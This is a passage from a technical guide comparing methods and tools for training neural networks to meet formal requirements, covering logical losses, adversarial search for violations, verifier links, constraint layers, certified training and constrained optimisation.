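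For their 2026 experiments, the team switched to a simpler rule. They gave the prediction loss a weight of 1 and multiplied the logical loss by

λ = 0.5 × (size of the prediction gradient) / (size of the logical gradient)

The logical loss therefore always contributes a gradient half as large as that of the prediction loss, whatever its units. This makes comparisons between logics fairer, but it also means that a tiny violation moves the weights as much as a serious one. The logical loss also contributes less as the network fits the data better, because the prediction gradient shrinks. When the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the prediction loss determines which way the weights move, because its gradient is larger. In the example with one weight, w would move back towards 0 in any units, and the requirement would remain violated. A real network has thousands of weights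 and can usually reduce both losses, but an engineer with a strict requirement may need a factor above 0.5.

### What the search costs

Each step of the search requires running the network forwards and then backwards to calculate a gradient. In the 2025 MNIST experiment, Flinkow and colleagues used 20 steps and 30 restarts, which makes 600 gradient calculations per image in each pass through the data, compared with one in ordinary training. Training one network on 60,000 images for 100 passes therefore takes 3.6 billion calculations. For the drone they used 50 steps and 80 restarts, or 4,000 calculations per example, which was feasible because the network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. The experiments took 26 hours and 37 minutes in total, with MNIST running on a data-centre graphics processor (an Nvidia A100) and the drone on one of Google's machine-learning chips.

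Vehicle's default search, with 10 points and 5 steps, needs about 50 calculations. For a property that does not refer to data points, such as the ACAS Xu properties, Vehicle's example code runs this search once per batch, since the region is the same for every example. The property-driven-ml library searches once for each example in the batch, which takes more computation but has the effect of adding restarts.

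In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues reduced the search to 20 steps and 2 restarts, or 40 calculations per image, for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Training all the networks, with seven logics and five repetitions, still took 3 days and 17 hours on one desktop graphics card, and verifying them took another 8 days and 19 hours. Using only two restarts particularly disadvantages logics with flat losses, so it is unclear how much of QLL's lead over DL2 and the fuzzy logics would remain with the earlier experiment's 30 restarts.

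## Which tools exist, and how do they differ?

Several tools handle some of the logic, search and balancing needed to train a network against a requirement, and they differ mainly in how much they leave to the engineer. DL2, from 2019, turns a formula into a loss and searches for violations. Vehicle also generates the verifier's input from the same specification. A group in Edinburgh used a theorem prover to prove that its loss function is correct.

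### DL2, Logic Tensor Networks and Pylon

A DL2 user writes comparisons between numbers such as network outputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and DL2 translates them into its own loss function. Given a trained network, DL2 can also search for an input that meets a user's condition. According to Flinkow and colleagues, the DL2 paper mentions boxes with separate bounds for each input, but doesn't explain why they would be useful and uses only epsilon-balls in its experiments.

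One DL2 requirement for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, concerns the total probability that the network gives to "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". Training pushes this total towards 0 or 1. A specification like this can make errors milder without forbidding them, so the network may still mistake a man for a boy but should rarely mistake him for a bicycle.

Both property-driven-ml and Vehicle now include DL2's logic, so an engineer can use it without the 2019 software.

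Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) use a fuzzy first-order language called Real Logic. The user writes formulas in which names stand for vectors and predicates stand for functions, often networks, that return a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For example, "Every cat is an animal" relates the outputs of a "cat" network to those of an "animal" network. "For all" combines the degrees of truth over the examples supplied, so LTN does not search for violations at points between them. The original package runs on TensorFlow, and LTNtorch is a PyTorch version from 2022.

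Pylon, also published in 2022, works with PyTorch. The user writes a constraint on the network's predictions as a Python function, and Pylon converts it into a loss using fuzzy logic, sampling or exact calculation. Flinkow and colleagues point out that Pylon handles only constraints on outputs and does not search for inputs that violate them. For example, it could train a network not to report two opposite faces of a die in any of the training photographs, but it could not search for slightly altered versions of those photographs in which the network still makes that mistake.

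Neither LTN nor Pylon connects to a verifier. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) contrasts both with the package it presents, whose constraint layers guarantee that the network's output meets the requirement.

### A training script in property-driven-ml

Version 0.2.7 of property-driven-ml, the one on PyPI, requires PyTorch 2.5.1 or later. It offers DL2, STL and several fuzzy logics, including Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and Reichenbach. Reichenbach's logic multiplies degrees of truth for "and" and uses 1 − a + ab for "a implies b". The package also offers ordinary Boolean logic for checking. Its list of logics does not include QLL, which did best in the team's 2026 experiments.

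The script below adapts the example on PyPI to images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Ordinary PyTorch code supplies the network (`model`), the optimiser, the data loader and one sample image.

```
import torch
from property_driven_ml import constraints, logics, training

device = torch.device("cpu")
logic = logics.DL2()
stable = constraints.StandardRobustnessConstraint(device, delta=0.05)
search = training.PGD(x_sample, logic, device,
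                      steps=20, restarts=10, step_size=0.01)

for x, y in loader:
    lo = (x - 0.1).clamp(0, 1)
    hi = (x + 0.1).clamp(0, 1)
    x_adv = search.attack(model, x, None, lo, hi, stable)
    logical_loss, satisfied = stable.eval(model, x, x_adv, None, logic)
    prediction_loss = torch.nn.functional.cross_entropy(model(x), y)

    loss = 0.5 * prediction_loss + 0.5 * logical_loss.mean()
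    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

The lines before the loop set the logic, the postcondition and the search. The postcondition is that no class probability changes by more than 0.05. To try another logic, the engineer changes only the line `logic = logics.DL2()`.

Inside the loop, `lo` and `hi` define the precondition, a cube with epsilon 0.1 around each image, clipped to the valid pixel range. The cube is at most 0.2 wide, so 20 steps of 0.01 are just enough to cross it. `attack` returns the worst point found for each image, and `eval` returns the logical loss at that point and whether the requirement held. The two `None` arguments replace the labels, which this requirement does not use because it compares two outputs of the same network. The last four lines are ordinary PyTorch training with a weighted sum of the two losses.

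The engineer is responsible for setting the bounds correctly. The example on PyPI uses the smallest and largest values in the whole batch as the bounds for every input. The resulting box contains every image in the batch, so the network would have to give almost the same output for all of them. This is harmless in a demonstration of the commands, but training with these bounds would make the network's output nearly independent of its input.

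The library's interface has also changed. In Flinkow's slides from October 2025, the constraint object contains both the precondition and the postcondition, and the call to `attack` takes no bounds. The `EpsilonBall` class in the slides can divide epsilon by the standard deviation used to rescale the images, so the engineer doesn't have to do that conversion by hand. In the same slides, GradNorm replaces the fixed weights, and AutoPGD is available as a search that needs no step size. An engineer should therefore follow the examples for the installed version.

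Flinkow's slides also adapt DL2's requirement on groups of classes to traffic signs. For each group, such as danger signs or speed limits, the total probability s must be at most δ or at least 1 − δ. With DL2 and δ = 0.1, the loss at s = 0.5 is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and on either side of 0.5 the gradient pushes s towards the nearer allowed range. PyPI lists this constraint as "group fairness", which is misleading because the groups consist of labels and the constraint does not compare how the network treats groups of people.

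### A training script in Vehicle

In Vehicle, the specification already contains the precondition and postcondition. The script below follows the pattern in Vehicle's documentation and uses the requirement for the car in a crosswind, saved as `car.vcl`.

```
import torch
import vehicle_lang as vcl
from vehicle_lang.loss.pytorch import load_specification

losses = load_specification(
    "car.vcl", logic=vcl.DifferentiableLogic.DL2)
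safe_loss = losses["safe"]

model = torch.nn.Sequential(
    torch.nn.Linear(2, 16), torch.nn.ReLU(), torch.nn.Linear(16, 1))
optimizer = torch.optim.Adam(model.parameters(), lr=0.01)

def controller(r):
    return model(r.reshape(1, 2)).reshape(1)

for x, y in loader:
    prediction_loss = torch.nn.functional.mse_loss(model(x), y)
    logical_loss = safe_loss(controller)

    loss = 0.5 * prediction_loss + 0.5 * logical_loss
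    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

`load_specification` compiles the file and returns one loss function for each property, here `safe`. `controller` gives the network the shape the specification declares, two numbers in and one out. `safe_loss` runs the search inside the box on each call and returns the logical loss. It does not take the batch `x`, because the requirement covers the whole box and does not refer to data points. The remaining lines match the previous script.

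The data and the specification use different units. The readings in `x` go straight into the network, so they must already lie between 0 and 1. The search works in metres, and the compiled loss applies the specification's `scale` function before calling the network. If the engineer forgot to rescale the data, the script would still run, but the two losses would train the network on inputs with different scales.

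After training, the engineer saves the network in the ONNX format and passes it to the verifier with the same specification:

```
result = vcl.verify(
    specification="car.vcl",
    networks={"controller": "controller.onnx"},
    verifier=vcl.Verifier.Marabou)
```

Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* warns that the verification command reads the network file repeatedly and does not detect changes between reads. If a training script overwrites `controller.onnx` during verification, the verdict could therefore combine results from two different networks. The engineer can avoid this by saving each version under a new name.

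Vehicle's documentation gives two conflicting default logics, DL2 and Vehicle's own. DL2 is more likely to be right because it appears in the function's signature, which software usually copies from the code. Stating the logic explicitly, as above, avoids relying on the default. The documentation lists only these two built-in logics, whereas Daggitt and colleagues listed five in 2025: DL2, Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager.

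Users can also add their own logic. Vehicle's *Differentiable Logics* describes a record with 13 entries, such as the number for "true" and the operation for "and". Its example resembles DL2 and uses 0 for "true". It uses 1,000,000 for "false" because Vehicle does not yet support infinite values.

The example contains mistakes that need correcting before it is used for training. It gives "x = y" the loss −|x − y|, so reducing the loss would push x and y apart. It gives "x ≠ y" the loss |x − y|, which is lowest when the two are equal. It defines "not" as 1/x, which divides by zero whenever the original statement holds.

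### How Vehicle divides a property

Vehicle compiles a property for training by separating the conditions that only limit the variables from those that involve the network. The first group sets the region to search, and the differentiable logic translates the second into a loss. The compiler uses its type-checker to determine which group each condition belongs to, then separates the groups while replacing named functions with their definitions.

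For the car, the property `safe` is "for all r, `near r` implies `steersBack r`". The definition of `near` limits both readings to the range from −3.25 to 3.25 and does not mention the controller. The compiler therefore attaches these bounds to "for all", and they reach the search as one list of lower bounds and one of upper bounds. `steersBack` does call the controller. With z for the controller's output plus 2x − y, its DL2 loss is

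max(−1.25 − z, 0) + max(z − 1.25, 0)

The separation affects the quality of training as well as its speed. If the compiler instead translated the whole implication with DL2, the implication would become "not near, or steers back". DL2 multiplies the violations of the parts of an "or", and "not near" is itself an "or" with one part for each of the four bounds. The loss would therefore be the violation of `steersBack` multiplied by the distances from the readings to all four bounds.

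With an untrained controller that always returns 0, the readings x = 1 and y = 0 violate `steersBack` by 0.75, and the loss would be

0.75 × 4.25 × 2.25 × 3.25 × 3.25 ≈ 76

At x = 3.2 and y = −3.2, close to a corner of the box, the violation is much larger, at 8.35. But two of the distances are only 0.05, so the loss would be about 0.87. A search for the highest loss would move away from the corner where the controller does worst. With the bounds attached to "for all", the search compares only the violations of `steersBack` and moves toward that corner.

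### What the Agda proofs establish

An error in Vehicle's compiler could still make the loss inconsistent with the verifier queries. To rule this out, Daggitt and colleagues formally defined Vehicle's core language, its loss function language and its query language. They proved in Agda that both translations are sound and that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent. For the car, this excludes a loss that searches up to 3.25 metres paired with a query that covers only 3 metres, or a query that omits the scaling.

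The equivalence holds only in a general sense. A perfect loss does not always prove the property, because Łukasiewicz logic can give an "or" the best possible value when neither part is fully true. A user-defined logic can be worse, as the entry for "x = y" shows, and no proof about the compiler can correct a logic that assigns the wrong numbers.

The proofs also concern a mathematical description of the translation, while the compiler that engineers run is a separate program written in Haskell. They do not close the implementation gap between exact and rounded arithmetic, or guarantee that the search finds every violation. The proofs are therefore a good reason to trust that training and verification concern the same requirement, but not a reason to expect that the network will pass verification.

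### A loss exported from a theorem prover

Wrong signs and missing cases also occur in research software. In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, Chevallier and Whyte (2022) examined a system by Craig Innes and Ram Ramamoorthy that teaches robots movements from demonstrations and logical rules. Innes and Ramamoorthy's paper and code defined "≠" differently, and the code lacked the loss for "until" that their paper described. Chevallier and Whyte therefore wrote the logic in the theorem prover Isabelle and generated the training code from it.

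Their requirements concern sequences of measurements, such as a robot's distance d from an obstacle at each time step. The user writes these requirements in linear temporal logic on finite traces, which adds "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the usual logical connectives. For example, "always 0.1 ≤ d" requires the robot to stay at least 0.1 from the obstacle. Another requirement forbids the robot from rising above a height of 0.4 until it has moved 0.6 to the side.

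At the last step of a sequence, "next A" is false for any A because there is no next step. "Not next A" is therefore true there, but "next not A" is false.

Chevallier and Whyte used Isabelle to define when a formula is true of a sequence. They then defined a loss and its derivative, and proved the derivative correct. Isabelle generated OCaml code for the loss and its derivative, and PyTorch calls this code during training. The other tools described here compute the derivative with the automatic differentiation built into PyTorch or TensorFlow.

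The loss for "and" is γ ln(exp(a/γ) + exp(b/γ)), the same operation as in QLL with p = 1/γ. Unlike in QLL, a comparison's loss never falls below 0. The soundness theorem states that the loss tends to 0 as γ tends to 0 if and only if the formula holds.

In training, γ must stay above 0, so the loss is positive even when the robot avoids the obstacle. The team used γ = 0.005 and sequences of 100 steps. If the robot stays far from the obstacle throughout, the soft maximum combines 101 values of about 0 and returns 0.005 × ln 101, or about 0.023. The network that learned to avoid the obstacle ended with an average loss of 0.0239, so nearly all of it came from the soft maximum rather than a violation. Someone who knew only the soundness theorem might expect a loss closer to 0.

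The guarantee does not cover how the measurements are calculated. The engineer still writes the function that computes the distance from the robot's path, and a mistake there would go unnoticed. The generated code also uses rounded numbers in place of Isabelle's real numbers. The Isabelle proofs cover the loss, not the trained network. During training, the pipeline evaluates the loss on the paths that the network predicts. It does not search for inputs that violate the specification or connect to a verifier.

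The first version was slow. It calculated the derivative separately for every measurement at every time step, and it could not use a graphics processor. A full test took a few minutes to a few hours.

Chevallier, Smola and colleagues therefore rebuilt the logic on tensors in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025). One tensor holds a batch of paths, with separate dimensions for time, measurement and path. They again proved the loss sound and its derivative correct, and still generate OCaml code for use with PyTorch. The new version also has a strong "next" operator, which is false at the last step, and a weak one, which is true there.

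The Isabelle pipeline and Vehicle use theorem provers for different purposes. The Isabelle pipeline is more useful to an engineer who worries about bugs in the loss, because it generates code directly from the definitions in the proofs. Proving something about a controller and its surroundings requires Vehicle or a similar tool.

### Reasoning engines and verification languages

DeepProbLog and Scallop also combine networks with logic, but they use the logic to compute the answer rather than to evaluate it. When the task is to add two handwritten digits, for example, the network recognises the digits and a logic program adds them. Training passes the gradient back through the program to the network. The program always follows the rules of addition, but the network can still misread a digit, and neither system checks the network's behaviour over a region of inputs.

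DNNV and CAISAR have specification languages like Vehicle's, but they don't train networks. Daggitt and colleagues say the two tools focus mainly on making different verifiers work together. According to Girard-Satabin (2024), in *[release] Update changelog*, CAISAR added support for several networks in version 2.0, from June 2024. An engineer can use either tool to check a network trained elsewhere, but has to write the training loss separately.

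### The tools compared

The table compares tools that produce a loss by how they handle the nine functions of a framework. "By hand" means the engineer has to supply the function.

| Function | DL2 | LTN and Pylon | property-driven-ml | Vehicle | Isabelle pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single specification | Loss only | Loss only | Loss only | Loss, verifier and theorem prover | Loss only |
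| 2. Units of the problem | By hand | By hand | By hand, apart from epsilon for images | Yes | By hand |
| 3. Independence | One logic | LTN: TensorFlow or PyTorch; Pylon: PyTorch | Several logics; PyTorch | Several logics; PyTorch or TensorFlow | One logic; PyTorch |
| 4. Flexible regions | Boxes | No | Boxes | Boxes | No |
| 5. Search | Yes | No | PGD or AutoPGD | Yes, and replaceable | No |
| 6. Balance | By hand | By hand | GradNorm | By hand | By hand |
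| 7. Separate measurement | By attack | By hand | By attack | By verifier | By hand |
| 8. Links to verifiers and proof tools | No | No | No | Both | Proofs about the loss only |
| 9. Error messages | Ordinary Python errors | Ordinary Python errors | Ordinary Python errors | Explains unsupported parts | Ordinary OCaml errors |

Vehicle covers the most functions, but it is still changing. According to the documentation for version 0.26.1, no stable version exists yet. The documentation for version 0.21.0 did not yet describe the training commands for Python and referred readers to the tutorial instead. The script that Daggitt and colleagues published in 2025 loads the loss with `load_loss_function`, while the current documentation uses `load_specification`.

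Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a change to Vehicle's code on 29 March 2026, along with 83 open issues. An early release, version 0.2.0, cut the time to compile a robustness requirement for one MNIST image from an estimated 50 years to 1.5 seconds, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of vehicle-lang*.

PyPI and Flinkow's slides give different addresses for property-driven-ml's source code, so a new user should check which is current. The team still used the framework for experiments published in 2026. DL2, LTNtorch and Pylon date from 2019 to 2022, so an engineer should test them with current versions of PyTorch before building on them.

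No tool in the table combines automatic balancing with a link to a verifier. An engineer who wants both can train with property-driven-ml, save the network as an ONNX file and verify it with Vehicle. The engineer has to write the requirement twice, in Python and in Vehicle's language, and check by hand that the two versions agree.

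## Can a tool guarantee the requirement instead of penalising violations?

For some requirements, it can. A constraint layer corrects the network's output before it is used, which rules out certain violations for every possible input. Certified training replaces the search for violations with a bound on the worst violation across a whole region of inputs, which makes the trained network much easier to verify. Constrained-optimisation packages treat the requirement as a condition to meet instead of a penalty to trade off, but the trained network may still violate it.

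### Correcting the output

PiShield adds a constraint layer after the network's last layer. The engineer lists the requirements in a text file as linear inequalities between outputs or as logical rules about labels. For a network that generates artificial medical records, for example, the engineer can write `y_0 - y_1 >= 0` to require that a patient's highest haemoglobin level is at least as high as the lowest.

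Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, explain the layer for linear inequalities with two requirements, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5. Before training, the software puts the outputs in order, here x₁ and then x₂. It then works out which values of x₁ leave a valid choice for x₂. The two requirements together imply x₁ > 5, so it adds this condition. When the network runs, the layer does the following:

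1. If x₁ is 5 or less, the layer raises it to just above 5.
2. The layer moves x₂ to the nearest value that is above 5 and no higher than the corrected x₁.

Suppose the network returns (7, 3), and "just above" means 0.1 above. The layer keeps the 7 and raises the 3, which gives (7, 5.1). If the network returns (3, 3), the result is (5.1, 5.1). Without the added condition, the layer would leave x₁ at 3, and no value of x₂ would then be valid.

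The order of the outputs determines which one changes. The layer turns (6, 8) into (6, 6) if x₁ comes first, but into (8, 8) if x₂ comes first. Stoian and colleagues therefore prefer to put the outputs that the network models best first.

The paper proves that the corrected output satisfies the requirements for every input, provided that the requirements don't contradict each other. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. According to the paper, the software implements "just above" by adding the smallest positive number the computer can represent. Taken literally, this fails for x₂ > 5, because 5 plus that number rounds back to 5. Writing x₂ ≥ 5.01 avoids the problem.

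The team tested the layer on five models that generate tables, using six data sets with up to 31 requirements each. The layer eliminated all violations, whereas without it more than half of the 30 combinations of model and data set produced tables in which most rows violated a requirement. The layer also made the data more useful for training other models. For one generator, the average F1 score of those models (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) rose from 0.344 to 0.409, although for another it barely changed. In 29 of the 30 combinations, the layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time needed to generate 1,000 rows. The number of added conditions can grow exponentially when many requirements share variables, but this did not happen in the experiments.

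An engineer can also attach the layer to a network that is already trained. The guarantee is the same, but most of the gain in quality disappears because the network never learns from the corrections. Even when the layer is present during training, the network cannot learn from every correction. If the layer replaces x₂ with a constant such as 5.1, a small change in the network's own x₂ has no effect on the result, and no gradient passes back through that output.

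### Layers for labels, alternatives and probabilities

In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues present a layer for networks that give each input several labels. The layer accepts any propositional logic formula about the labels, whereas an earlier layer by two of the authors restricted how rules could depend on each other. They also adapt the prediction loss to the layer. Stoian and colleagues report results for CCN+ on road traffic videos with 243 requirements, such as that a pedestrian cannot be on the left and right pavements at once. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1, rose from 0.288 to 0.303.

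CCN+ corrects the labels by applying rules, whereas the Semantic Probabilistic Layer assigns zero probability to every forbidden combination of labels. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define the probability of a combination y as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's own probability, c is 1 if the combination satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose that anything labelled "cat" must also be labelled "animal", and the network independently gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "animal" a probability of 0.5.

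| Labels | Network | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Cat, not animal | 0.4 | 0 |
| Animal, not cat | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.17 |

With hundreds of labels, listing every combination is impossible, so the layer compiles the formula into a circuit of sums and products. The time per prediction grows in proportion to the circuit's size, which can be very large for a complicated formula.

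The Disjunctive Refinement Layer (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025, *Beyond the convexity assumption*) extends the linear layer to requirements containing "or", such as "if the zip code is 98004 or 98005, the house costs more than $400,000". The valid values of an output may then form several separate ranges. If a value must lie between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 6, the layer moves 2.5 down to 2 and 3.5 up to 4. On the housing data, one generator with the linear layer still violated a requirement in every row, and the other four did so in 3% to 24% of rows. The new layer removed all violations. Discarding invalid rows did not work for the unconstrained generators, which produced no valid row in 24 hours. Generating 1,000 rows took 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with the new layer and 0.05 to 0.15 seconds without it. As with the linear layer, the number of conditions can grow very quickly in the worst case.

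*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer for continuous outputs that need a probability. The layer also sets the probability of forbidden outputs to zero and rescales the rest, but the rescaling requires an integral over the allowed region. The layer represents the probability density with polynomials so that software can calculate this integral exactly. Most of the calculation happens once, before training.

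In experiments, the layer predicted where pedestrians, cyclists and cars on a university campus would go next. On the first of two maps, an ordinary network placed about 20% of its probability on buildings and other obstacles, and the most similar earlier system placed 49% there. The new layer placed none there and gave higher probability to the positions that people reached. The main limitation is that exact integration becomes much harder as the number of outputs grows. The campus experiments had two outputs, the coordinates of a position.

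### Which requirements a layer can enforce

These layers process one input at a time, but that is enough for many controller requirements. For the car in a crosswind, the controller's output must lie within 1.25 of y − 2x, where x is the current reading and y is the previous one. An engineer could pass both readings through to PiShield's layer as extra outputs and put them first in the order. Some valid output exists for every pair of readings, so the layer would leave the readings alone and change only the controller's output. A limit of 1.24 would keep the output strictly inside the requirement, giving an allowed range of −3.24 to −0.76 at x = 1 and y = 0. If an untrained controller returned 0 there, the layer would change it to −0.76.

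The same approach works for the second ACAS Xu property, which holds if the intruder is closer than the property's limit, the aircraft itself is slower than its limit, the intruder is faster than its limit, or "clear of conflict" scores no higher than at least one of the other four pieces of advice. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer accepts linear inequalities joined by "or", so it could enforce this property. If the variables are ordered with the inputs first and "clear of conflict" last, the layer lowers the "clear of conflict" score to the highest of the other four whenever the network would violate the property.

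The corrected output may still be poor advice. The layer makes the smallest correction that satisfies the formula, and the output may jump at the edge of the region where it starts correcting. Although a layer guards well against a known error, it is therefore a weak substitute for training. An engineer should measure how often the layer intervenes, because frequent corrections mean that the network has not learned the requirement.

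Robustness is different because it compares the network's outputs at two inputs. If a network labels a picture of a shirt "shirt" and a slightly altered copy "sneaker", each label is valid by itself. A layer that receives only the altered copy has nothing to compare it with. The same problem arises for Lipschitz robustness and for the requirement that a higher income never lowers a credit score.

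### Training on a provable bound

Certified training addresses robustness by calculating bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs. The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper bound through each layer. For a weighted sum, the lowest possible value combines the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. The highest possible value uses the opposite bounds.

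Take a small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

y = 2 − h₁ − h₂

The requirement is y ≥ 0, and it holds because the true minimum of y is 0. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2. From these ranges, IBP gives bounds of −2 and 2 for y, which do not prove the requirement. IBP treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could both reach 2 at once, but h₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and h₂ is then 0. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives a simpler example without h₂, where the bounds are exact.

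Certified training calculates the loss from the bound. Here the bound misses the requirement by 2, and gradient descent changes the weights to close the gap. Halving the weights on h₁ and h₂ gives y = 2 − 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂, whose lower bound is 0. This proves the requirement for the entire region, because

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss calculated from the bound

After this change, the true minimum of y is 1, so the network can no longer return 0.5 even where that would fit the data. Certified training produces networks simple enough for loose bounds to work, and such networks fit the data less well.

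A bound calculated around the training images does not cover new images, so the engineer must still verify the network on test images. Mao and colleagues compared methods this way, using networks with the same architecture. In the table, "certified" is the CSat for the requirement that the correct label scores highest throughout the epsilon-cube.

| Images | Epsilon | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Certified |
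|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

Training for certification reduces accuracy slightly on handwritten digits but greatly on photographs. In return, the network's robustness is easier to verify than after training on violations found by PGD. At an epsilon of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network reached 88.7% accuracy, and an attack failed on 72.4% of the images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. For the certified network in the table, the verifier certified 64.4% of images, close to the 67.7% on which the attack failed.

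The certified networks in the table were trained with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the loss from the bound and the loss from an attack. A related method, SABR, calculates bounds only for a small box around the point an attack finds. Both usually keep more accuracy than plain IBP, but neither loss is a true upper bound, so the verifier still has to prove that the network meets the requirement, even when the training loss is low.

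Mao and colleagues report that training on tighter bounds often works worse than training on looser ones, such as intervals. Researchers attribute this to sudden jumps in the loss as the weights change. However, *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that intervals fail to certify ordinarily trained networks.

### Libraries and recent results

CTBENCH is also a library that puts the main certified training methods into one code base, and CTRAIN (2025) is another. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used CTRAIN to tune four methods automatically. They looked for the best available combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy, rather than reporting a single network per method.

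Nearly all earlier results were worse than some combination they found. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP improved by about 2 percentage points on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, progress has stalled, and plain IBP, introduced in 2018, is still among the best methods.

Researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the same test images they use for the final results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. They list the CTBENCH study among those that tuned on test images, so the figures in the table above are probably somewhat too high.

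Verification also remains slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged.

### From robustness to other properties

Mao and colleagues state that existing certified training algorithms cover only epsilon-cubes, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of change. But interval bounds work for any hyper-rectangle, and an engineer could combine the bounds according to a formula. For each comparison s ≤ t, the software would compute an upper bound on s − t over the region. An "and" of comparisons holds throughout the region if all their upper bounds are 0 or less, and an "or" holds if at least one is.

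The rule for "or" is sound but strict. For the second ACAS Xu property, the same piece of advice would have to score at least as high as "clear of conflict" across the whole box. A network that satisfied the property with "weak left" in one half of the box and "weak right" in the other would fail the test unless the software split the box.

Interval bounds also cause difficulty in the car example because they ignore that the controller's output depends on the same readings as 2x − y. Over the car's whole box, 2x − y ranges from −9.75 to 9.75, and adding interval bounds on the output can only widen this range, so even the perfect controller, y − 2x, would fail. Dividing the box into a 16-by-16 grid solves the problem for that controller, since the bounds in each square then stay within ±1.22. With two inputs this takes 256 squares, but the same grid with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, would need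 more than a million boxes.

### Treating the requirement as a constraint

Constrained-optimisation packages start from a different formulation: make the prediction loss as low as possible subject to g ≤ 0, where g measures the violation. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, describe a PyTorch library that does this with the Lagrangian,

prediction loss + λ · g

The software adjusts the multiplier λ during training, unlike an ordinary penalty weight. At each step, it updates the network's weights to reduce the sum and changes λ in proportion to g, keeping λ at or above 0. The multiplier therefore keeps growing as long as the requirement is violated.

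In the earlier example with the prediction loss w² and the requirement w ≥ 1, where a fixed penalty weight left w at 0.5, g is 1 − w. The Lagrangian method, starting from w = 0 and λ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 for both, gives:

| Step | w | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.608 | 1.487 |
| 50 | 0.966 | 1.961 |
| 100 | 0.9997 | 1.9997 |

The method finds the right weight for the requirement without a separate search. The target also no longer depends on the units, since measuring the violation in kilometres would only require λ to reach 2,000 instead of 2. The path to it still depends on the units, and in centimetres the same step size would raise w to 280 by the third update. Gallego-Posada and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of method can work well in practice but may diverge in general.

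Even in the successful run, w never quite reaches 1, so the requirement is still slightly violated when training stops. With a neural network, the software can also miss violations because it measures g on small batches of data and, for a requirement over a region, only at the points that a search finds. If g is the average of a signed loss such as QLL's, wide margins at some inputs can offset violations at others. DL2's loss avoids this problem because it is never negative.

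*NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) describes a package whose solver, PyGRANSO, chooses its own step sizes and checks constraint violation before it stops. That check is stricter than stopping after a fixed number of passes through the data, but it covers only the constraints as the engineer measured them. In 2022 the solver did not support training on small batches, which made it impractical for large data sets.

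PyGRANSO may be more useful for finding violations than for training the network. One of its examples searches for an altered image that a classifier mislabels but that is still similar to the original, as measured by a second network. The same approach could search for violations in regions with slanted boundaries, such as those of the gliding drone.

A stronger guarantee requires more than a multiplier. Kurscheidt and colleagues describe DeepSaDe, a 2024 system that combines gradient descent with constrained optimisation to guarantee that the network satisfies logical formulas, including those with "for all".

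### Choosing and combining

| Requirement | First choice | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| A relation among the outputs for one input | Constraint layer | Whether the corrected outputs are good |
| A limit on the output that depends on the current input | Constraint layer that also receives the input | The same, and jumps at the edge of the region |
| The label must not change under small perturbations | Certified training | Each new region, with a verifier |
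| A more complex property over a region | Logical loss with a search | The whole region, with a verifier |
| An average over the data, such as an error rate for one group of people | Constrained optimisation | The average on new data |

An engineer can combine a constraint layer with a logical loss by calculating the loss on the network's output before the layer corrects it. The corrected output always meets the requirement, so its DL2 loss would be 0 and would have no effect on training. With the loss on the uncorrected output, the network learns to meet the requirement itself, and the layer corrects only the outputs that still violate it. A second logical loss, calculated after the layer, could train the network to make the corrected output robust.

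MTL-IBP, a certified training method, already combines a bound with an attack. For a general property, the engineer could replace the attack's prediction loss with a logical loss at the worst point the attack finds, and calculate bounds only for the parts of the formula where intervals are tight enough.

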